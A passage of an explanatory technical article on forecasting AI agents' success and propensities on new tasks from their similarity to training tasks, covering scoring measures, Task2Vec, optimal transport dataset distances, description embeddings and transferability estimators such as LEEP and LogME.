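# Predicting an agent's behavior on new tasks from their similarity to its training tasks

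## What is being predicted, and how is a prediction scored?

One way to predict how an AI agent will behave on a new task is to measure how similar the task is to those it was trained on, and to infer from that similarity whether the agent will succeed or whether it will behave safely. An agent is a system that acts to complete a task, such as a robot's control program or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Testing alone cannot replace these predictions. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that organizations have time to test only some of the tasks an agent will face, and that an agent in use will very probably meet combinations of demands that no test covered.

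Suppose a software company has an agent that learned to fix reported bugs in one group of open-source projects, and now wants it to write tests for another project. Bug-fixing is the source task and test-writing is the target task. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a similar case. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open language model for programming, was fine-tuned (trained further) on 491 successful bug-fixing runs. This raised the share of bugs it fixed on a standard test set from 7.0% to 20.6%, but its success rate at writing tests fell from 9.0% to 2.8%. Researchers call such a loss negative transfer. A forecaster might have expected the training to carry over, because both tasks involve reading unfamiliar code, finding the right file and editing it.

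Bug-fixing and test-writing are close by at least one simple measure. Text search with the command grep made up 35.4% of the agents' exploration commands in bug-fixing and 37.4% in test-writing. Bug-fixing data does not always do harm, since a larger collection of it, SWE-smith, raised test-writing performance slightly, to 10.6%. Xie and colleagues took 500 training runs either from the 12 repositories (project code collections) that the test set uses or from 500 different ones. Training on the varied repositories worked better, although this comparison used only a small set of easier bugs. Whether similarity predicts anything therefore depends on which features of the tasks the forecaster compares and which outcome they forecast.

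### Agents, tasks and novelty

A language model agent consists of a model and its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code through which the model acts. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each combination of model and scaffold as a separate agent. A forecast for one combination may not hold after a developer changes the scaffold. In robotics, the corresponding term is "policy", which is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes camera images and an instruction and returns the robot's next action.

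*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as τ = (p(s₀), l, R). Here p(s₀) is the range of starting situations and how likely each one is, l is the instruction, and R is a rule that assigns 1 for success or 0 for failure based on everything that happened. The definition fits software work equally well. When an agent fixes a bug, the starting situation is the repository as the agent finds it, the instruction is the text of the bug report, and the success rule is the set of tests that the repaired code must pass.

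The training distribution is the population of cases that the training examples came from. A target task is in-distribution if it comes from the same population and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. Three kinds of novelty in out-of-distribution tasks matter for prediction.

A new task may differ from the training tasks in its surface features. For example, a robot that learned to put a carrot on a plate on a white table may now face a blue table, though the right movements are the same. Language researchers have a related notion, covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as a change in the inputs while the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

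A new task may also combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Xie and colleagues split coding work into reasoning, exploring the repository, running existing code, writing a solution and checking it. An agent may have practiced all of these, but never in the proportions or order that a new task requires.

The most demanding case is a task that requires new behavior. Gao and colleagues test for this by asking whether an expert would act differently, as when "pick bottle" becomes "rotate bottle". They include changes that no camera can detect, such as a heavier or more fragile object. Two tasks can therefore look identical but require different behavior, which is a problem for any measure that compares appearances.

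A task can also be new to the forecaster but not to the agent. When Ge and colleagues hold out a task, they remove its results from the data that trains their prediction method, but the agents' developers may have trained on similar material or on the task itself. *SWE-QA* (2025) illustrates this uncertainty. An agent answering questions about code averaged 68.59 points on 12 well-known repositories and 64.98 on three from a newer collection, possibly because less of the newer code had leaked into training data. But scores for individual repositories ranged from 62 to 75 points, so three repositories are weak evidence.

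### Targets of prediction

A transferability estimator predicts which of several trained models will do best on a target task after fine-tuning. The user passes labeled examples from the target task through each candidate model, computes a score from the model's internal features, and ranks the candidates by score (*How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025). The score takes little compute to calculate, and none of the candidates has to be fine-tuned. The scores give a ranking, but the size of the gaps between them may mean little. On a dataset of pet photographs, a difference of 0.09 in LogME, a popular score, corresponded to an accuracy gap of 2.5 percentage points for some pairs of models and 0.5 for others.

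Such a forecast is about the model after further training. A company about to deploy an agent as it stands needs to know what the agent can already do, without any practice on the target task. The two forecasts can differ widely. In the results that Xie and colleagues collected, the same 32-billion-parameter model fixed 7.0% of the bugs before fine-tuning and between 20.6% and 40.2% afterwards, depending on which bug-fixing dataset it was trained on. Evidence that similarity predicts performance after fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that it predicts the performance of an agent that won't be fine-tuned.

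For an agent as deployed, the easiest thing to predict is how several new tasks rank in difficulty. A ranking is enough for a benchmark designer who wants a mix of easy and hard problems, but deciding whether to deploy the agent requires an estimate of its actual success rate.

Forecasting the outcome of a single run is even harder. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two bugs in the web framework Django that the same agent attempted ten times each. The agent fixed one bug nine times and the other once. Knowing those rates would help an operator decide where to use computing time, but not which of the ten runs on a bug to stop. Task similarity has the same limit, because all ten runs attempt the same task and therefore get the same score.

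Competence and propensity need separate forecasts as well. Competence is what an agent can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes propensity as what an agent tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but favors one gender. The system is able to produce the best allocation but doesn't, because of its tendency to favor that gender.

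Ability and propensity also relate to success differently. In the standard model of ability, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is neither too weak nor too strong. One of their test items offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, but a reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first. Evidence that similarity predicts ability therefore does not settle whether it predicts propensities, including unsafe ones.

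An agent's success can change while its habits stay the same. *ISO-Bench* (2026) compared coding agents at speeding up two programs that serve language models, vLLM and SGLang. Each agent kept its preferred approach on both. Claude Code mostly avoided the solution that human engineers had chosen. It had the highest success of any agent on vLLM, but the same approach failed on SGLang.

### Scoring a prediction

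A common way to measure similarity between tasks is to represent each one with an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compare the embeddings. Cosine similarity compares their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Agents can also be compared this way. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) built an eight-number profile of how each of 111 agent configurations worked on one half of 413 repositories, then looked for the nearest profile from the other half. The nearest profile belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance.

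Forecasts can be scored in several ways. Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how close the predicted and actual values come to a straight line. Rank correlation uses only their order. Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items, subtracts the number of pairs the forecast puts in the wrong order from the number it puts in the right order, and divides by the total number of pairs. *Ties Matter* (2023) shows that a noisy but roughly linear forecast can score higher than a perfectly ordered but nonlinear one on Pearson, and lower on Kendall. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022) points out that rank measures can be unstable when several models perform almost equally, because tiny fluctuations can reorder the models and change the score sharply.

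Mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and outcome, measures how accurate the forecast's level is. A small invented example shows how much accuracy on level can differ from accuracy on order. The last two columns show a forecaster who predicts the agent's average success rate, here 0.3, for every task.

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast | Error | Constant guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
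| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The forecast's rank correlation is 1, and its Pearson correlation is also 1 because the values happen to lie on a straight line. But its average error is 0.5. A user who used it to pick the easiest task would choose correctly, but one who relied on the predicted 70% success rate for task C would see the agent fail nine times in ten. The constant guess is much closer to the actual success rates but doesn't rank the tasks.

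In a real example from robotics, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind used a video-generating model to simulate what eight robot policies would do (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately and correlated strongly with results on physical robots, but they were all too low. The error can also vary between policies. In a comparison reported in *PrimeSim* (2026), one video model's forecasts had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the policies' success rates in a conventional simulator, yet they were 12 to 18 percentage points too low for the three strongest policies. This would mislead a developer looking for the best version of a policy, who most needs accurate forecasts for the strongest candidates.

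Forecasts of individual successes and failures need other measures, such as AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It does not depend on how common success is, but in agent evaluations a high value may come only from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual success rates, so about 70% of the runs with a 70% forecast should succeed. Halving every forecast would ruin calibration without changing AUROC.

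The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both qualities. Even an ideal forecaster cannot always score zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%. The best possible forecast, 0.7, still has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, because no knowledge of the task can remove the remaining randomness.

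A score can also improve when an agent learns very little. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, when its actual success rate per step was 0.057. Much of the resulting improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails.

For this reason, every method needs a simple baseline to beat, and the right baseline often scores well above random guessing. Ge and colleagues used each coding agent's average success rate on past tasks as the forecast for every new one. This baseline used no information about the new task, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.718 on a set of bug-fixing problems, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the problem. Their best method, which also used features of the tasks, reached 0.841. The task information therefore added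 about 0.12, but the gain would look almost three times as large if measured from 0.5, the score for random guessing.

Some methods predict worse than a baseline that ignores the target task. Singh and colleagues tested six transferability estimators on a widely used set of image models and datasets, and compared them with a fixed ranking based mainly on model size. The best estimator averaged 0.57 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives extra weight to the top ranks, while the fixed ranking averaged 0.91.

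## How is the distance between two tasks measured?

A forecaster needs a distance that they can compute before anyone has run an agent on both tasks. This rules out the count of grep commands that made bug-fixing and test-writing look alike. Researchers commonly use one of three such distances. Task2Vec compares which parts of a fixed neural network matter for each task. The optimal transport dataset distance measures how much the examples of one task would have to change to become the examples of another. The third distance compares text embeddings of the tasks' written descriptions.

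### Task2Vec

*TASK2VEC* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) presents an embedding designed for image classification tasks, such as telling species of rodents apart. The method starts with a probe network that stays the same for every task. The paper used ResNet-34, a standard image model already trained to recognize many kinds of objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

For each task, the method passes the images through the probe and trains a new final layer, the classifier, to produce the task's labels. It then measures how much each weight in the rest of the network matters to the classifier's predictions, and averages the results over each filter, a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern. The embedding is the resulting list of numbers, one per filter, so its length doesn't depend on how many classes the task has.

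The measure of how much a weight matters is its Fisher information. If a small nudge to the weight barely moves the predicted probabilities, the weight has low Fisher information for this task. If the probabilities change a lot, it has high Fisher information. For a network that gives label y the probability p_w(y|x) on image x, the Fisher information matrix is

F = E[∇_w log p_w(y|x) · ∇_w log p_w(y|x)ᵀ].

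Here ∇_w is the gradient, a list of how steeply the log-probability changes with each weight. E averages over the task's images and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A network with a million weights would have a matrix with a trillion entries, so Achille and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which holds each weight's average squared gradient but no information about how weights act together.

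Images on which the classifier is unsure count the most. In a simple two-class model, an image contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If the classifier is confident about every image, all the entries of the embedding shrink towards zero, so the embedding's norm, or overall size, reflects the task's difficulty. Achille and colleagues found that, on real tasks, the norm correlated with the error rate on test images.

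To compare two tasks, they divide each entry by the sum of the two tasks' entries for that filter, and take the cosine distance between the results:

d_sym(F_a, F_b) = d_cos(F_a / (F_a + F_b), F_b / (F_a + F_b)).

Each entry is divided by the sum of the two tasks' entries for that filter because different parts of a network have weights of very different scales. Suppose a probe has three filters, and two tasks have the Fisher vectors (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1). Dividing by the sums 6, 2 and 1 gives (0.67, 0.5, 0) and (0.33, 0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.49, so their distance is about 0.51. Without the division, the distance would be only 0.11. The large first entries would dominate, and the third filter, which matters to only one of the tasks, would hardly count.

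The division also makes the distance depend on how large the vectors are. If every entry of the first vector were ten times larger, the plain cosine distance would stay at 0.11, but the normalized distance would rise from 0.51 to 0.90. Harder tasks tend to have larger embeddings, so two tasks of the same kind can be far apart by this measure just because one is harder.

Achille and colleagues embedded 1,460 tasks, drawn from photographs of plants, animals and clothes. Distances between the species tasks broadly followed biological taxonomy, and bird tasks from two separate datasets were close to each other. The match with taxonomy was imperfect, partly because closely related species may need very different visual features to tell them apart, and partly because some tasks had too few images for a good embedding.

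The clothing tasks are a harder test, because tasks from the same dataset use the same kind of photographs and differ only in their labels. When Achille and colleagues embedded these tasks using the network's average internal responses to the images, the tasks formed one uninformative cluster. Task2Vec placed the task of recognizing jeans close to the tasks of recognizing denim and ripped clothing.

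### Why transfer needs a direction

A symmetric distance is the same from A to B as from B to A, but training on A may help with B much more than the reverse. Pretraining on a large, varied task such as ImageNet often helps more than pretraining on a simple task that is closer to the target. Achille and colleagues therefore subtract a bonus for the complexity of the source task:

d_asym(a → b) = d_sym(a, b) − α · d_sym(a, t₀).

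The term t₀ is the "trivial embedding", the default vector that their estimation method returns when a task is trivial or has too little data. They treat a source as more complex the farther it is from t₀. They found that α = 0.15 worked best with their probe. Suppose one source is 0.30 from the target and 0.20 from t₀. Its score is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. A more complex source that is 0.35 from the target and 0.80 from t₀ scores 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23, so it is the better choice even though it is less similar to the target.

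They tested this on the practical problem of choosing which of several specialized image models to build a new classifier on. One set of 50 target tasks covered only species, and another mixed species with clothing. The table gives the average increase in error compared with the best available model.

| How the model was chosen | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.5% | 112.5% |
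| Always the general ImageNet model | 30.2% | 75.7% |
| Symmetric distance | 42.5% | 40.3% |
| Asymmetric distance | 10.0% | 29.2% |
| Model2Vec | 6.8% | 27.8% |

On the species tasks, picking the model trained on the most similar task was worse than always using the general model. Achille and colleagues suggest that very similar tasks may be too simple to produce models that transfer well.

The Task2Vec paper acknowledges that its method describes only the task and ignores the model that will do it. Two models trained on the same data get the same position, even if one is much better. The paper's extension, Model2Vec, adds a correction for each model, learned from that model's results on other tasks. This improved the choice of model a little, but it requires a record of past performance. Task2Vec's limitation is serious for agents, because two agents with the same training data but different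 scaffolds would receive identical forecasts.

The distances also depend on the probe. When Achille and colleagues replaced ResNet with an older design, VGG-13, the error increase on the species tasks grew from 10.0% to 38.0%. Applying the method to other kinds of data therefore requires finding a suitable probe.

*Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applied the embedding to text, using the language model GPT-2 and next-word prediction as the task. Batches of general web text were on average 0.27 away from batches of Wikipedia articles, while two web batches were 0.24 apart and two Wikipedia batches were 0.21 apart. The embedding can therefore distinguish kinds of text, which is a weaker result than predicting performance on them. *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020) tested embeddings of this kind as a way to predict transfer between language tasks.

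In *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) use Task2Vec to place a new task near familiar ones when only a few examples are available. They report that the embeddings remain usable with so little data if the probe is adequately pretrained.

Task2Vec failed in a test on molecules. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compared it with measured relationships between 12 tasks in Tox21, a collection of toxicity data, and found a correlation of 0.03. Using the full Fisher matrix gave −0.08, so the off-diagonal entries that Task2Vec discards do not explain the failure. Comparing the tasks' gradients directly gave 0.65. The test did not adapt Task2Vec to molecules, and a better-suited probe might have done better.

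### Reusing what the optimizer has stored

Fisher information takes time to compute, because the software has to square the gradient of each example separately. Most developers train networks with Adam or a similar optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). These optimizers already keep a running average of squared gradients for every weight. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) skip the separate calculation and use these stored averages in place of the Fisher diagonal.

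The Fisher calculation squares each example's gradient and then adds up the squares, while Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring. For two examples with gradients of 3 and −3, the Fisher calculation gives 9 + 9 = 18 and Adam's gives 0. Adam's running average also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

The approximation worked about as well as the original. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on 22 datasets and used both versions to rank the datasets by how well each would prepare the model for another. Computing the Fisher values took about 14.4 hours in total, while loading the stored values took less than a tenth of a second.

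For classification and regression targets, stored values ranked the best of 21 candidate sources 6.7th on average, while Fisher values ranked it 9th. Stored values also ranked the best source higher on average in the other three comparisons. But for question-answering tasks, they scored about two points lower on NDCG, which measures the quality of the whole ranking. In a separate experiment on merging models, the approximation was less reliable when the models had not finished training.

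The shortcut still requires training a model on each task. It also needs the optimizer's stored values, which developers rarely publish when they release a model. It therefore suits a team that has trained its own models on many tasks and wants to compare those tasks afterwards.

### Transport between datasets

*Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) defines a distance that needs no probe and no training. The distance is the least total change needed to turn one dataset's labeled examples into the other's. Changing an example adds more to the total if its features (the numbers that describe the input) have to change a lot, or if its new label is very different from the old one.

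Measuring the distance between labels is the difficult part, since there is no obvious answer to how far "car" is from "dog". Alvarez-Melis and Fusi represent each label by the examples that carry it. The distance between two labels is then the cost of rearranging one group of examples into the other. The full cost of moving an example x with label y to an example x′ with label y′ is

d((x, y), (x′, y′)) = (d(x, x′)^p + W_p(α_y, α_y′)^p)^(1/p),

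where α_y is the distribution of examples labeled y, W_p is the transport cost between two such distributions, and p sets how heavily large distances count.

A small example with p = 1 shows how labels affect the distance. Two tasks have the same inputs, 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the distance between their inputs alone is zero. One task labels them low (0, 1) or high (2, 3), and the other labels them even (0, 2) or odd (1, 3). Turning "low" into "even" leaves 0 in place and moves 1 to 2, an average move of 0.5. Turning "low" into "odd" moves 0 to 1 and 1 to 3, an average of 1.5. Likewise, "high" is 1.5 from "even" and 0.5 from "odd". If each number is matched to itself, only the labels differ, and the distances for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. No other matching gives a lower average, so the distance between the tasks is 1.

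Grobelnik and Vanschoren (2022), in *Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning*, count this use of labels as an advantage over Task2Vec, although they chose Task2Vec for their own work on automated network design. This overstates the contrast, because Task2Vec also uses labels, through the trained classifier, which is why it could separate clothing tasks that share the same photographs.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested their distance on collections of small images, mostly handwritten characters. MNIST was closer to EMNIST, a collection of letters, than to USPS, which contains digits as MNIST does. EMNIST was also the best source for transfer to MNIST. The distance also correlated with transfer between text classification datasets. In that experiment, fine-tuning BERT on another dataset first often made it much worse at the target.

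A later test found moderate correlations. In *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how far accuracy after transfer fell short of accuracy after training on the full target dataset. On the character images, the rank correlation between distance and shortfall was about 0.40. On text, the Pearson correlation was 0.48, so distance accounted for about 23% of the variation in shortfall. Their outcome measure differs from the one in the original test, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

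Computing the original distance exactly for n examples can take time proportional to n⁵ log n in the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi reduce this time by summarizing each label's examples with an average and a covariance (how the features vary together). The resulting estimate can be lower than the exact distance but never exceeds it. Even so, the existing transport methods ran out of memory when Nguyen and colleagues ran them on datasets of more than about 30,000 examples.

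A faster version projects each labeled example onto a random line, turning it into a single number. On a line, matching the two datasets in sorted order minimizes the total distance the points have to move. Averaging this minimum over thousands of random lines gives the distance between the datasets, and the computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of examples. On the text datasets, this version took about a tenth as long as the exact method and had the same Pearson correlation with transfer.

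Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately left out the loss function, which defines what counts as an error, and the type of model. They argue that a distance independent of these choices is valuable in itself. As with Task2Vec, a forecaster therefore gets the same score for a weak model and a strong one. The method still relies on a pretrained network for text. Sentences have no natural distance between them, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi first had to turn them into lists of numbers with BERT.

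### Comparing descriptions

A forecaster can measure distance without any examples by running a description of each task through a text embedding model and comparing the embeddings by cosine similarity. *Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents* (2025) does this for tasks on websites, using a short text that gives the starting site and the user's request. Ideally, tasks on the same site would cluster together, since they tend to share a workflow. Smaller embedding models had trouble separating tasks on a shopping site from tasks on the administration pages of such a site.

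Some researchers embed examples of a task instead of its description. *Instruction Embedding* (2024) distinguishes embedding a single instruction whose task is not yet known from embedding a whole dataset for a known task. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025) averages the text embeddings of a task's examples into one vector. Similarity between source and target tasks had a correlation of 0.29 with the improvement from a system prompt (standing instructions for a language model) optimized on the source tasks, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in improvement.

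A name or a description may also miss what makes two tasks alike. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) selects image models using only task descriptions and class names, and warns that similar class names may not capture how relevant a source task is. It therefore also compares the tasks' general domains and how fine-grained their classes are. Domains count only as the same or different, because domains with similar names may not contain similar-looking images.

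### What the measures need and leave out

| | Task2Vec | Transport distance | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Labeled examples of both tasks | Labeled examples of both tasks | A description of each task |
| Other requirements | A suitable probe network | A meaningful distance between inputs | A good embedding model |
| Main cost | Training a classifier and computing gradients for each task | Matching examples for every pair of tasks; slow for large datasets unless approximated | One pass through the embedding model per task |
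| Leaves out | The model that will do the task; how weights act together | The model and the loss function | The model, and whatever the description omits |

A measure that ignores labels can be useless even when it draws on the right model. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B the same questions in several versions that differed only in the required answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state just before the answer is identical in every version. A similarity score based on that state identified the best source version 20% of the time, no better than chance. A score based on Fisher information in the output layer, which also reflects the model's errors, identified it 66.7% of the time.

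On 100 ordinary text domains, where the inputs also differed, internal states scored 46.3% and Fisher information scored 45.7%, compared with 4.2% for random choice. Labels help most when the tasks have similar inputs.

Task2Vec and the transport distance use labels only to group the examples. Achille and colleagues point out that swapping the labels leaves the Task2Vec embedding unchanged, and the same is true of the transport distance. Suppose a system has learned to sort requests into "allow" and "refuse", and a new task has the same requests with the two answers reversed. Both methods would give a distance of zero. That is reasonable if a developer will train a new classifier, the use both methods were designed for. But a system deployed on the new task without further training would get every case wrong.

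Agent tasks usually come without labeled examples. To apply Task2Vec or the transport distance, a forecaster would need a substitute for the labels, such as successful runs, which don't exist for a task that no agent has tried. *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents* (2023) uses agents' results instead of labels to learn its embeddings. Text embeddings are the easiest to use before deployment because they require only the instruction. But "fix the failing test" has the same embedding in a small, tidy repository as in a huge one, unless the forecaster adds a description of the code.

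## Can a score on a model's features predict how well it will transfer?

A transferability estimator takes the model into account, which Task2Vec and the transport distance do not. It can therefore give different forecasts for a weak model and a strong one trained on the same data. Most of the research is on image classification, where users are typically choosing among a dozen or so pretrained models.

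### Scores from the labels a model predicts

Suppose a source model sorts pictures into dogs and cars, and the target task is to tell wolves from buses. Every label the model can give is wrong for the new task, but the labels may still be informative. If the model calls wolves dogs and buses cars, a developer can work out the right answer from the wrong one. Negative conditional entropy (NCE) measures how much uncertainty about the target label y remains once the source label z is known:

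NCE = −H(Y|Z) = Σ P(y, z) log P(y|z).

The sum runs over all pairs of labels. The highest possible value is 0, reached when each source label occurs with only one target label. NCE originally required two sets of labels for the same inputs. *LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using the source model's most probable label for each target example as z.

Their own estimator, LEEP (Log Expected Empirical Prediction), uses the model's probabilities for every label, not just the most probable one. The table shows a made-up example with four labeled pictures.

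| Picture | True label | Model's probability of "dog" | Model's probability of "car" | Resulting probability of the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wolf | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | wolf | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

Running the model on the pictures gives the two middle columns of probabilities. The next step is to estimate how often each target label goes with each source label. The "dog" column adds up to 2.0, of which the wolves contribute 1.6, so P(wolf|dog) = 1.6/2.0 = 0.8 and P(bus|dog) = 0.2. Similarly, P(bus|car) = 0.8 and P(wolf|car) = 0.2.

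The third step combines these numbers into a simple predictor. For picture 1, the probability of "wolf" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. LEEP is the average logarithm of the probabilities in the last column:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) θ(xᵢ)_z = (ln 0.74 + ln 0.62 + ln 0.68 + ln 0.68)/4 ≈ −0.39,

where θ(xᵢ)_z is the model's probability of source label z for picture xᵢ. A model that gave "dog" and "car" equal probability on every picture would score ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. NCE for the same four pictures is 0, its maximum, because the most probable source label separates wolves from buses perfectly. The model's doubt about picture 2 lowers LEEP but not NCE.

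Nguyen and colleagues prove that LEEP is never higher than the average log-probability that the best new classifier would achieve on the same examples. This holds if the model's other layers stay fixed and the classifiers considered include LEEP's simple predictor. A trained classifier may do much better than the simple predictor, so a low score doesn't rule out good transfer.

### Scores from the model's features

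Other estimators use the model's features (the numbers it computes just before its final layer) instead of the source labels, so they can score models that have no classifier.

The H-score is high when the classes have very different average features and the features don't duplicate one another:

H = tr(Σ⁻¹ Σ_B).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features over all target examples, Σ_B is the covariance matrix after replacing each example's features with the average for its class, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. With a single feature, H is the share of the variance that lies between classes. If one class has the values 1 and 3 and the other has 5 and 7, the total variance is 5 and the variance of the class averages is 4, so H = 4/5 = 0.8.

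LogME asks how probable the target labels are under a linear predictor with unknown weights w:

LogME = max over α, β of (1/n) log ∫ p(y|F, w, β) p(w|α) dw.

F holds the features. A larger α means the weights are likely to be closer to zero, and a larger β means the labels contain less noise. The integral averages over all possible weights instead of using only the best ones. Features that fit the labels only for a narrow range of weights therefore get a lower score, which guards against overfitting. With more than two classes, the method treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and averages the results.

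TransRate comes from Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*. It estimates how much information the features carry about the labels, using the "coding rate", roughly the number of bits needed to store the features to a given precision ε:

R(Z, ε) = ½ log det(I + ZZᵀ/(nε)),

TransRate = R(Z, ε) − Σ_c (n_c/n) R(Z_c, ε).

Z holds the features of all n examples, shifted to average zero, and Z_c holds those of the n_c examples in class c. The score is high when the features are diverse overall but compact within each class.

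TransRate depends on whether classes lie in different directions, so it can be low even when a classifier can separate them. Suppose a single feature equals −1 for every example of one class and 1 for every example of the other. The H-score is 1, its maximum for a single feature. But the coding rate of each class equals that of the whole set, so TransRate is 0. Real networks have hundreds of features, so their classes have more directions in which to differ, but the example shows that two reasonable scores can give opposite results.

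The k-nearest-neighbor (k-NN) estimator is the simplest. Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, split the target's training images into 80% and 20%. For each image in the smaller part, they find the 200 images in the larger part with the most similar features and predict the most common label among them. The score is the share of correct predictions:

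k-NN score = (number of held-out images labeled correctly) / (number of held-out images).

### Early results

The first results for LEEP looked very strong. Nguyen and colleagues made 200 target tasks by drawing between 2 and 100 classes at random from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. For two source models and two ways of retraining them, LEEP's Pearson correlation with accuracy after retraining was between 0.94 and 0.98.

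Much of this success may have come from the number of classes. Tasks with more classes tend to be harder and to have lower LEEP scores. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* tested this with a baseline that only counts the target's classes. Across four datasets, the baseline's average weighted Kendall's tau (which gives extra weight to the top ranks) was 0.87, and LEEP's was 0.88. When every task had the same number of classes, LEEP's average fell to 0.42.

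LEEP also did worse in the original paper's tests on small balanced datasets, where the number of classes was fixed at four or five. Its correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.80. The tasks had only 30 or 50 examples per class, so scarce data may also explain the drop.

In those tests, the H-score's correlation in small-data settings was between 0.74 and 0.90 for a model pretrained on CIFAR-10, but close to zero for one pretrained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 model has only 64 features, while the ImageNet model has 512, more than the number of images in any of these tasks. Having more features than images makes the covariance matrix in the H-score impossible to estimate well, which is a likely reason for the near-zero correlation.

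Results also varied between target datasets. Huang and colleagues used the scores to choose between seven network designs trained on ImageNet, and between copies of one design, ResNet-18, trained on 11 different datasets. The targets were CIFAR-100 and FMNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing. The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Estimator | Designs, CIFAR-100 | Designs, FMNIST | Source datasets, CIFAR-100 | Source datasets, FMNIST |
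|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| LEEP | 0.97 | −0.49 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| H-score | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| LogME | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| TransRate | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

A developer who trusted LEEP because of its 0.97 correlation on CIFAR-100 would have tended to choose the worse designs for FMNIST. These figures are rough because, with only seven designs, one or two can change a correlation greatly. TransRate was the most consistent of the five scores, but its inventors ran the comparison, and it did badly in some later tests.

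### Does the same estimator keep winning?

Papers that introduce an estimator usually test it on their own selection of models and datasets. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* examined how much this selection matters by constructing 715,000 variations of an experiment, each combining a pool of source models, a target dataset and a way of measuring agreement with the true ranking. The study compared LEEP, the H-score, LogME, N-LEEP and GBC. N-LEEP replaces the source labels in LEEP with clusters found in the model's features, and GBC measures how much the target classes overlap in feature space.

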